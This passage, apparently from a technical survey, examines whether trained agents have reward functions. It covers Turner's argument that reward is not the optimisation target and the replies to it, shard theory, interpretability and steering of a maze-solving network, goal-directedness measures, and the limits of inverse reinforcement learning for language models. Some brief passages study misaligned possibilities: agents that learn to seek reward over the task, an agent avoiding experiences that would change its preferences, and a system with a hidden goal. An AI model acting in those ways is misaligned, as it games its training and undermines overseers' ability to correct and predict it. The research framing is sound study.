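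Turner's main example of a reward that doesn't express a preference is potential shaping. The shaped reward from the first section gives the robot 0.45 for reaching the middle square. Trainers who use it chose that number because it helps the robot learn, and they don't care whether the robot is ever in that square.

### Whether agents come to seek reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. When the button is pressed, the robot's active computations are mostly about trash, such as recognising it and picking it up, so training strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but by then it acts on the strengthened computations, which give it no reason to press the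 button. A robot that could foresee the result might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up trash.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it, such as the red colour of the doors in the first section's mazes. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms reach an optimal policy, but they assume that the agent tries everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

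Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagrees with the prediction. He argues in the comments on the post that once a system understands the world well, it will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour the first policy. The two policies get the same reward only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which it rarely does in practice. Lukas Finnveden adds that an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes, who sides with Turner, answers that an agent that has come to like the task first may avoid experiences that would change what it likes. Training methods also have other built-in pressures, which can favour an agent that gets slightly less reward.

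Turner has since narrowed the argument. The original version held that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 Turner weakened this to the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A note from September 2023 limits the post to policy-gradient training without a model of the environment. In 2025 Turner added that a language model's earlier training on text could give it thoughts about reward from the start, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest for language models, and the original argument fits best when a network starts from random weights, as in most video-game experiments.

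The outcome of this dispute doesn't settle whether trained agents have reward functions. A robot that always clears up trash and ignores the button maximises a Markov reward of 1 for each piece of trash. Turner's argument shows only that this reward may differ from the one used in training. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, commented that the paper already contained this point and that calling the training reward an "objective" was just a choice of words. Arguing that the agent has no reward function requires a further claim about the structure that training produces.

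### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope make such a claim in shard theory, which they first proposed for people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates an influence on later decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and they think that human values consist of shards.

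One can write this picture down, more formally than its proponents usually do, as a score for each plan p in a situation x:

score(p, x) = w₁(x)u₁(p) + w₂(x)u₂(p) + …

Each u is what one shard favours, and each weight w is how active that shard is in the situation. If the weights never changed, the sum would be a single utility function. According to shard theory, the weights change a great deal, so someone may care about a friend's feelings at dinner and hardly at all while driving to work. Turner expects the same of AI systems, and in the discussion of the post describes the policy of an advanced system midway through training as "contextually activated heuristics of varying sophistication" rather than one clear objective that is active everywhere.

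### The maze-solving network

To test this view on a real network, Turner supervised a study of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained for their work on goal misgeneralisation. The agent controls a mouse that looks for cheese in randomly generated mazes. Its network has 3.5 million parameters, takes only an image of the maze as input, and chooses a direction to move or stays put. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region of squares in the top-right corner, and reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the run. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

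In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether features of the maze predicted if the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model with three features was right 82.4 per cent of the time on mazes that were not used to fit it, which is over a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese".

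| Features in the model | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4 |
| All three | 82.4 |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9 |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9 |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7 |

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They emphasize the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. An agent that discounts future rewards should care how many steps away the cheese is, but not how close it is in a straight line through walls.

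The evidence for this last effect is weak. Leaving the feature out lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but when Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not lower accuracy. They also examined 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, including the original one. The effect was zero or reversed in four of them, while the other two features had effects in the same direction in all 13.

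### Editing the network

Mini and colleagues also inspected the network's activations. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and 11 of these channels had high activations wherever the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The contrast was weaker across all the squares of 30 mazes, where the action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 per cent when the other maze was chosen at random and 0.88 per cent when its cheese was in the same place.

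Setting a single activation out of 32,768, in one channel, to 5.5 often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this effect with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target square. Averaged over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, it was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. Even at 0.695 a step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3 per cent of the time. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

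Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, and applying both edits together produced both effects. This suggests that the two influences have partly separate mechanisms, as shard theory would predict. But adding the cheese vector did nothing, and neither did subtracting the corner vector. If each vector simply set the weight of one goal, both adding and subtracting it should change the mouse's behavior.

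These edits are stronger evidence of where the network stores information about the cheese than of it having several goals. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. An agent with a single reward for reaching cheese would also ignore cheese it could not detect, and would walk to a place where it wrongly detected some.

The finding that a goal has its own channels did not hold for a network studied later. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network trained on a game in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to reach a gem. This network used the same channels for every object and varied only the level of activation. In a maze without locks, where the agent could have gone straight to the gem, it collected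 the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94 per cent of the time. The results come from one game and mostly from one stage of training, and edits this large put the network in states it doesn't normally reach. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, which tests the original maze network for influences that depend on context, presents its observations only as starting points for further research.

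### Replies from defenders of reward functions

Defenders of reward functions can accept all of these results, because a reward function can describe an agent's behaviour without being represented anywhere in the agent. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest path between two points, though nothing in the light measures time. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem likewise derives a utility function from preferences, whatever mechanism produces them. Looking inside a network and finding no reward function therefore doesn't show that its behaviour can't be described by one.

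A single reward function can also produce choices that depend on several influences. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0.8 for reaching the corner, either of which ends the run, and γ is 0.9. At the decision square the corner is five steps away, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.47. If the cheese is two steps away, it is worth 0.81 and the mouse goes for the cheese. If the cheese is eight steps away, it is worth 0.43 and the mouse goes for the corner. The mouse's goal would appear to depend on the maze, although the reward function is the same in both cases.

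This reward would not reproduce the straight-line effects, but a slightly different one might come closer. Members of Turner's team have suggested one in which the mouse earns a fixed amount for the cheese and a little at every step for being near the corner, though they doubted that it would hold up. The bottle cap's reward function always works, because the network sees only the current picture, but no one can use it to predict what the mouse will do in a maze without first running the network there.

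Turner answers that the important test is how well a description predicts behavior. Infinitely many reward functions agree with the training reward wherever the cheese is in the corner, and most of them are no use for predicting what the mouse does in other mazes. Before seeing the test runs, Turner predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and look for cheese once there, because training had strengthened both habits. The success of this prediction supports thinking about what training reinforces. It is less clear that it counts against reward functions, since "go to the corner, and get cheese if it is near" is easy to write as a reward. Deciding between the two would require fitting a reward model and a shard model to the same mazes and comparing them on new ones. Mini and colleagues did not attempt this.

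### Grading a candidate goal

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) provides half of such a comparison. It measures how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases the measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

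A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because agents may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. In an MDP, these are the maximal causal entropy policies from the first section, with every possible noise parameter β. The score of the observed policy π is

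MEG_U(π) = max over π̂ of E_π[Σₜ (log π̂(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|))]

where π̂ ranges over these policies and |A| is the number of available actions. The first term is how well π̂ predicts each action the agent takes, and the second is how well a uniform guess does.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each with probability one half. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policy π̂ that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For a uniform guess, the average is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese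 has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0.

Multiplying the utility function by a constant, even a negative one, doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore also scores 0.19. If the utility function is unknown, an observer can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, but it also gives the best candidate's score, so the observer can learn that none of the candidates predicts much.

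MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score for the best utility function they could find stayed high. The optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted their behavior better than the true reward did. A utility function can therefore score highly without being the goal the agent was trained on.

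The score also depends on which variables the candidate goals refer to. If the utility function may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the bottle cap problem again. If the observer leaves out a variable that the agent pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the agent has none. MEG also covers only the situations the agent has been in, so for the maze network during training, utility functions for the cheese and for the corner region would score about the same.

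### Goals attributed by the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject attempts to find goals inside networks or to measure them from behaviour. They argue that a goal is something an observer attributes to a system, and that goals cannot be measured objectively.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly argue that the same behavior fits many descriptions of a goal, at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger, and it may want the cheese now or later. Each description can be made more specific without end, and the observer has to choose which ones to compare. If Dennett is right that successful prediction justifies attributing a goal, several attributions can be equally justified. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score such as MEG measures how well a system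 fits the framework someone uses to model it.

They also raise cases that they think MEG handles badly. In one, a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. Moving at random gets it there as well as any other policy, so nothing distinguishes a mouse that seeks the hole from one that doesn't. But MEG gives this case a score of 0, meaning no evidence either way, because every policy achieves the same utility and MEG therefore uses the most random one as its prediction. Their objection about several agents is stronger. If two mice compete for the cheese and each responds to the other, predicting their behavior from a goal may take too much computation to be feasible.

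They argue against looking inside networks for goals because many different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters differed. They then used a second classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance.

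This result is weak evidence about trained agents. The networks sorted points and never acted in an environment, so their tasks are "goals" only in a loose sense. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of probe they used may have caused the failure. Their probes also read weights, whereas the research they criticise examines activations, the numbers a network computes while it handles an input. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels in activations. Running the 1,000 networks on points from both tasks would probably reveal which task each had learned, so the test shows at most that this information is hard to extract from the weights.

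The argument about description doesn't depend on the experiment, and it is much harder to answer. It is a philosophical version of a result from the theory of equivalence classes, that the evidence fits many goals and the observer's choice of states determines which ones are candidates. Some attributions are still better than others. Once an observer has chosen the variables and the utility functions to compare, anyone who calculates the mouse's score will get 0.19, and a candidate that predicts the mouse's behavior in a new maze is better than one that doesn't.

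Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. For safety, they would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents want. They concede that simulations have to anticipate how people will use AI systems, which nobody can do reliably.

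## Whether behaviour can show that a reward model is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function even for an agent that has no goal, so the result is informative only if some behaviour could have shown that no reward function fits. Under the most common model of a noisy agent, no behaviour in a single environment can show this, because every stationary policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is exactly optimal for some Markov reward.

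### A reward that fits any policy

The proof uses the maximal causal entropy agent from the first section. Its bonus for unpredictable choices in state s is λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s), where a larger λ makes the agent noisier. Let π̄ be the policy that the observer has measured, and define the reward as

R(s, a) = λ log π̄(a | s)

An agent with this reward could follow any policy p. Its average reward in state s, plus its bonus there, would be

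λ Σₐ p(a | s) log π̄(a | s) − λ Σₐ p(a | s) log p(a | s) = −λ Σₐ p(a | s) log [p(a | s) / π̄(a | s)]

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and π̄, which is 0 if they are the same and positive otherwise. So no policy can score more than 0 in any state, and π̄ scores 0 in every state. π̄ is therefore optimal, and every state has a value of 0.

Suppose a robot turns left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent of the time, and the weight λ on the entropy bonus is 1. The log-policy reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for turning left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for turning right. The robot's average reward is −0.50 and its entropy bonus is 0.50, so its score is 0. If it turned left 90 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise to −0.36, but its bonus would fall to 0.33, for a score of about −0.04. If it always turned left, it would get no bonus and score −0.22.

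Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the other rewards that explain the same policy. Choose any value v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward makes π̄ optimal and gives the states those values:

R(s, a) = λ log π̄(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Setting v to 0 gives the log-policy reward, and other choices of v add potential shaping to it. With four states and three actions, a reward has 12 entries. The three action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers per state, or 8 in total. The observer chooses 12 numbers to match 8, so no data remain to test the fit.

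Skalse and Abate show that Boltzmann-rational agents have the same property. The only policies that neither model can match are those that give some action a probability of 0, because the logarithm of 0 is infinite. Even these policies would rarely show that a model is wrong, because Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as one that occurs very rarely.

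The log-policy reward is like the bottle cap's reward, but for noisy behaviour. An agent with this reward would care only about taking each action with the right frequency, not about which state came next. A weighted coin that lands on "left" 80 per cent of the time has such a reward too. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume that the agent is short-sighted in this way, so the reward they return may do little more than restate the behaviour. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the agent has the goal the reward describes, or any goal.

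### Wrong assumptions end up in the reward

Because the fit is always perfect, the observer also cannot tell from it when the behavioural model is wrong. Suppose a robot chooses equally often between a small reward now and a larger one ten steps later, so the two are worth the same to it. If its discount factor is 0.95, the later reward must be 1.67 times as large as the earlier one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that it is 2.87 times as large, which fits the robot's choices equally well.

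In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one. Their scale runs from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for two that rank them in reverse. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward about 0.5 or more from the true one. This is a worst case, and an observer who can rule out some rewards in advance may avoid it, if the true reward is not among them. A wrong noise level does not cause this problem, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

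Small errors in the measured policy can be just as harmful. Suppose an agent with β = 1 prefers left by 0.02, and so goes left 50.5 per cent of the time. With the opposite preference, it would go left 49.5 per cent of the time. After 10,000 observations, the standard error of the measured share is still half a percentage point, so the observer could easily get the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness.

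Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer can't learn both the reward and the behavioural model from the same data by looking for the simplest combination of the two, because some of the simplest combinations are useless. For example, an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward.

### An agent that alternates

In all of these cases, some Markov reward describes the agent's goal, even if the observer picks the wrong one. Now suppose that the goal depends on history. An agent repeatedly returns to the same state, where it chooses between actions A and B, which both lead to the same place. It gets a reward of 1 whenever its choice differs from the previous one, so it alternates between them. This is the guard robot's task with a single door.

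The standard way to measure a policy is to count how often the agent took each action in a state and divide by the number of visits. After 1,000 visits, the counts are 500 each for A and B, so the observer estimates that each has probability 0.5. The log-policy reward is −0.69λ for both actions. Every other reward in the equivalence class also makes A and B equally good, so the observer concludes that the agent doesn't care which it takes.

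The observer would expect the agent to be just as happy if it had to choose A every time, but that would take away nearly all of its reward. More data doesn't help, because the proportions only get closer to 50/50. The equivalence class doesn't contain the true goal, because no Markov reward over this state assigns more reward to alternating than to repeating.

The worst-case method of Lazzati and Metelli doesn't help either, because its guarantee assumes that the true reward is one of those that fit the data.

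### Comparing choices after different histories

The observer's mistake was to pool the visits. The observer can check whether the policy is stationary by comparing choices in the same state after different histories. The alternating agent always takes B after A, and A after B. A fair coin flipped 20 times would alternate perfectly only about once in 524,000 tries. Reward-machine inference uses the same comparison to determine the number of nodes.

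This history test shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the past, but not that its goal does. Suppose A and B are bushes with one berry each, and each bush regrows its berry only while the agent is at the other. The observer's records don't show which bush has a berry. An agent that wants only berries will also alternate. Its goal is an ordinary Markov reward of 1 per berry, and it uses its memory only to keep track of which bush has a berry, which it can't see.

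Adding the last action to the state would explain both agents' behaviour. The berry picker uses its last action to infer where the berries are, whereas the other agent's goal itself depends on its last action. An observer can tell the two apart by putting berries on both bushes and letting the agent see them before each choice. The berry picker then no longer has a reason to alternate, but the other agent does.

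Watching an agent for longer may never show whether a reward model is wrong. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) study when data from one fixed policy can distinguish two models of an environment that responds to the agent's past actions. They prove that if both models give the same probability to everything the policy can produce, the odds between them never change, however much data the observer collects.

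Visiting every state is not enough to avoid this. In one of their examples, an agent in a corridor first sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run. Waiting produces a random observation under both models. Running shows the cue again under the model in which the environment stores it, and produces a random observation under the other. An agent that always waits visits both of the states that store the cue without showing whether the stored cue affects later observations.

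The alternating agent has the same problem. It never visits bush A twice in a row, so its records don't show whether the bush would have been empty the second time. Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that takes two candidate models and a policy, and either certifies that the policy's data can't separate the models or identifies an action that would. In three of their four test environments, the existing policy's data couldn't separate the models, but the experiment the algorithm identified did. Someone still has to propose both models, so the algorithm can't help an observer who doesn't know about the bushes.

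If the agent can compare whole runs, as a language model can, the observer can also ask which runs it prefers. The alternating agent prefers the run A–B to A–A and the run B–A to B–B. As with the guard robot's two doors, no Markov reward can produce both preferences. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, each piece of evidence is compatible with a set of rewards, and only rewards in every set remain possible. Here no reward is in every set, so the Markov model is wrong. The answers are evidence about the agent's goal only if it acts on the preferences it reports.

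### One reward for several environments

Some reward function always fits a policy from one environment, but there may be no single reward function that fits the policies from two or more environments. Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors, with a charger behind one of them, and the run ends when it goes through a door. Let x be the extra reward for going left, whatever is there, and let c be the value of reaching the charger. With λ = 1, the log-odds of going left (the logarithm of the probability of left divided by the probability of right) equal the value of the left door minus the value of the right door.

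| Charger | Robot goes left | Log-odds of left | What the reward must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the left door | 80 per cent | 1.39 | x + c = 1.39 |
| Behind the right door | 50 per cent | 0 | x − c = 0 |
| Behind both doors | Not yet observed | ? | x = log-odds of left |

The first row alone fits both a robot that wants only the charger (c = 1.39) and a robot that only likes turning left (x = 1.39). The second robot's reward is the log-policy reward. It predicts 80 per cent left wherever the charger is, so the second row rules it out, and the two rows together give x = c = 0.69. These rows cannot show that the model is wrong, because two unknowns can match any two percentages. With chargers behind both doors, the model predicts log-odds of 0.69, so the robot should go left 67 per cent of the time. If it goes left 90 per cent of the time, no reward of this form fits.

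The same reasoning works in general. Suppose the observer measures the policies π₁ and π₂ of one agent in two environments with the same states and actions, but different transition functions τ₁ and τ₂ or different discount factors. If one reward R(s, a) explains both, the formula from Cao and colleagues must give the same result in both environments for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ τ₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

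With four states and three actions there are 12 of these equations. The unknowns are the values of the four states in each environment, so there are eight. One combination of them has no effect on the equations, because adding a constant to every reward changes all the values without changing anything the agent does. The unknowns can therefore absorb at most seven of the 12 equations. This leaves at least five conditions that contain only quantities the observer knows. A goal that is the same Markov reward in both environments satisfies all five, and two unrelated policies would almost certainly break them. With |S| states and |A| actions, the minimum number of conditions is

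|S||A| − (2|S| − 1)

With two actions, only one condition is certain for any number of states, so this test is much weaker for agents with few options.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent, which is seven here. Cao and colleagues state the result in a form more useful for testing. If the two environments are different enough, either no reward fits both policies or only one does, up to a constant.

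Sometimes no number of environments is enough to find the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. The agent can't affect the weather, so its choices can't reveal whether it likes sunshine. This doesn't weaken the test, because if adjusting the unknowns can satisfy fewer of the equations, the observer has more conditions left to check.

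The observer doesn't need to know λ if it is the same in both environments, because dividing every equation by λ only rescales the unknown values. If the agent is noisier in one environment than in the other, the ratio of the two noise levels is one more unknown, which leaves at least four conditions. With real data, the conditions will never hold exactly. Rolland and colleagues warn that the number of equations used up in solving for the unknowns is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, and they give a version of their result for estimated probabilities.

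If the conditions fail by more than the errors allow, at least one assumption is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which one. The discount factor may be wrong, or the goal may depend on the environment, as with "always be able to return". Rolland and colleagues know that some tasks have no Markov reward, but they assume that the agent is optimising one. They use the equations to find a reward, not to check that one exists.

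The alternating agent would pass this test. If it alternates in every state of every environment, its pooled choices are always 50/50, which a reward of 0 for everything explains. Only the history test detects the alternation. Conversely, an agent whose choices depend only on the current state passes the history test, even if no single reward fits its behaviour in two environments.

### What the agent believes about a new environment

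The equations for two environments contain the true transition probabilities, but an agent acts on its beliefs about what will happen, which may be wrong in an environment it doesn't know. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this limits an observer's ability to predict an agent's behaviour, even when the observer already knows its goal. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

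In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and aims to make as many patients as possible healthy. The observer wants to know which one it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level. In the original data, 40 of 100 patients had that blood pressure without the second drug. All 40 were healthy with treatment 1, and 20 of them were healthy with treatment 0.

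The data don't show what would happen to the other 60 patients at the new blood pressure. Treatment 1 leads by 20 patients among the 40, and among the 60 it could be ahead by 60 or behind by 60. The system may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 patients or worse by as much as 40. Both beliefs are consistent with everything it has seen and done, so the observer can't rule out either decision.

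Bellot and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind. The range is narrower the more often the new condition occurred in the original data. If the whole range lies on one side of 0, the observer can rule out a decision. Watching the agent in more environments that it understands narrows the range further. If the observer knows that the environment will change but not how, they can't rule out any decision from the data.

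They also consider a system with a hidden goal, which pursues its own idea of health. When the official measure counts a patient as healthy, the system agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. The possible lead of treatment 1 then runs from −64 to +82 patients, instead of −40 to +80. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the range is −100 to +100 and the behaviour has no predictive value.

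A reward model's failure in a second environment may reflect the agent's beliefs rather than its goal. An observer could let the agent practise in the new environment until its beliefs are accurate. For a trained network, though, practice may mean further training, which could change the goal the observer wanted to measure.

### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. If the state is the whole text so far, every goal about the text is Markov, and the reward model is almost impossible to refute. The history test can't be applied, because different histories never lead to the same state. The environment test is also of little use while the model writes without interruption, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The transitions can vary only when something else responds, such as a user or a software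 tool.

The log-policy reward is especially easy to find for a language model, because the model calculates the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the logarithm of that probability by λ produces a reward that explains the model's behaviour perfectly but gives the observer no new information.

A test is therefore informative only if the possible rewards are restricted. Suppose the observer looks at 1,000 responses to one prompt and allows only rewards that are a weighted sum of 100 features, such as length or politeness. The response probabilities give 1,000 equations in 101 unknowns (the weights and one constant). This leaves at least 899 conditions that the probabilities must satisfy, so the model can easily fail. But a failure may mean only that the features were badly chosen. Rolland and colleagues extend their theorem to such restricted rewards and observe that fewer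 features make the reward easier to identify.

In 2025, Jared Joselowitz and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the training goals of language models. Their method treats every comparison between two responses as equally informative. Several members of the team then tried to improve on it in *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), which gives extra weight to comparisons where the inferred reward ranks the responses wrongly or scores them almost equally.

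The researchers trained four small language models, with 135 million to 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The training reward came from an existing toxicity classifier, so they knew the true reward. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses to the same prompts, one from before training and one from after. They then inferred a reward by fitting a small network to score the later response higher. The table gives their results for the largest model. The AUC measures how well the inferred reward separates the two kinds of response, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The distance measures how much the inferred reward differs from the true one, ignoring scale and any added constant.

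| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, maximum margin | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Extra weight on failures, maximum entropy | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Same, with true toxicity labels, maximum margin | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Same, with true toxicity labels, maximum entropy | 0.909 | 0.628 |

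In Patel and colleagues' table, the version without labels best predicts which response came from the trained model, but it is further from the true reward than either standard method, although they describe it as the most faithful. The versions with true labels are closer, but an observer who doesn't know the goal would not have those labels.

They also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but this helps only if the true reward is still in the set. Their method assumes that the later response in each pair is better, although training doesn't make every response less toxic. The method gives extra weight to the pairs where the inferred reward disagrees with this assumption, and in some of them the inferred reward may have been right. This may explain why the fit improved while the distance grew.

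The inferred reward was still useful for training. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of one model on it, about 6 per cent of the model's responses were toxic, compared with about 9 per cent with a standard inferred reward and 4 per cent with the true reward. A reward can work well enough for training yet describe the original goal poorly, because many different rewards lead a model to produce similar text.

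Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, worked with a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They start from a common training objective, which maximises a reward but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier self. The best policy for this objective multiplies the earlier probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Solving for the reward of a response y to a prompt x gives

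R(x, y) = λ log [π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + C(x)

where π₀ is the model before training, π_E is the model after it, λ is the strength of the penalty and C(x) is a constant for each prompt. This is the log-policy reward again, measured relative to the earlier model. It exists for almost any change to a model, including one that has nothing to do with a goal. If someone added random noise to the weights, the formula would still produce a reward that explains the result exactly. Since the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, the formula also can't show whether the model would prefer one prompt to another.

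Beigi and colleagues therefore approximate this reward with a separate network. They train it to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four from the earlier model. To check the method, they trained Llama 2 on each of five known reward models and compared the reconstructed rewards with the originals. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89, and the reconstructed and original rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order in 84 to 88 per cent of cases.

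They then trained the earlier model on each reconstructed reward and asked GPT-4 to compare the new models' responses with those of the original trained models. It preferred the new models' responses in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and they require only that the reconstruction explain the change in behaviour faithfully enough to find and correct its causes.

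This is good evidence that a much smaller network can detect signs of a training reward in a model's responses. It is weaker evidence that the trained model has that reward as its goal. The researchers also trained a model directly on pairs of responses, without fitting a separate reward network, and this reproduced the original behaviour slightly better. GPT-4 preferred this method's responses 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 48.1 per cent for the reconstructed reward. Matching the behaviour therefore doesn't favour an explanation with an explicit reward over one without.

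Both studies also treat each response as a single action with no later consequences, so they can't detect goals that extend over several steps. A harder test could use a model that works with software tools. The observer could fit a reward function to the model's choices, change how the tools respond, and check whether the reward function predicts the new choices better than an imitation of the old behaviour does.

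## Whether trained agents keep the same preferences across situations

The test with two environments can fail because the agent has different goals in each. An observer who learned the agent's goal in one environment would mispredict its behaviour in the other, however much data they had.

A goal is context-dependent if the reward for a step also depends on some feature z of the situation, the context. The reward then has the form R(s, a, s′, z), where z might be the time of day or the person the agent is working for. If the state records z, R is an ordinary Markov reward, as in the parcel task. If the state leaves z out, the observer's log mixes the behaviour from all the contexts:

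π̄(a | s) = Σ P(z | s) π_z(a | s)

Here π_z is the agent's policy in context z, and P(z | s) is how often that context occurs in state s. Inverse reinforcement learning takes π̄ as its input, although the agent may not follow π̄ in any context.

### Two contexts and two objects

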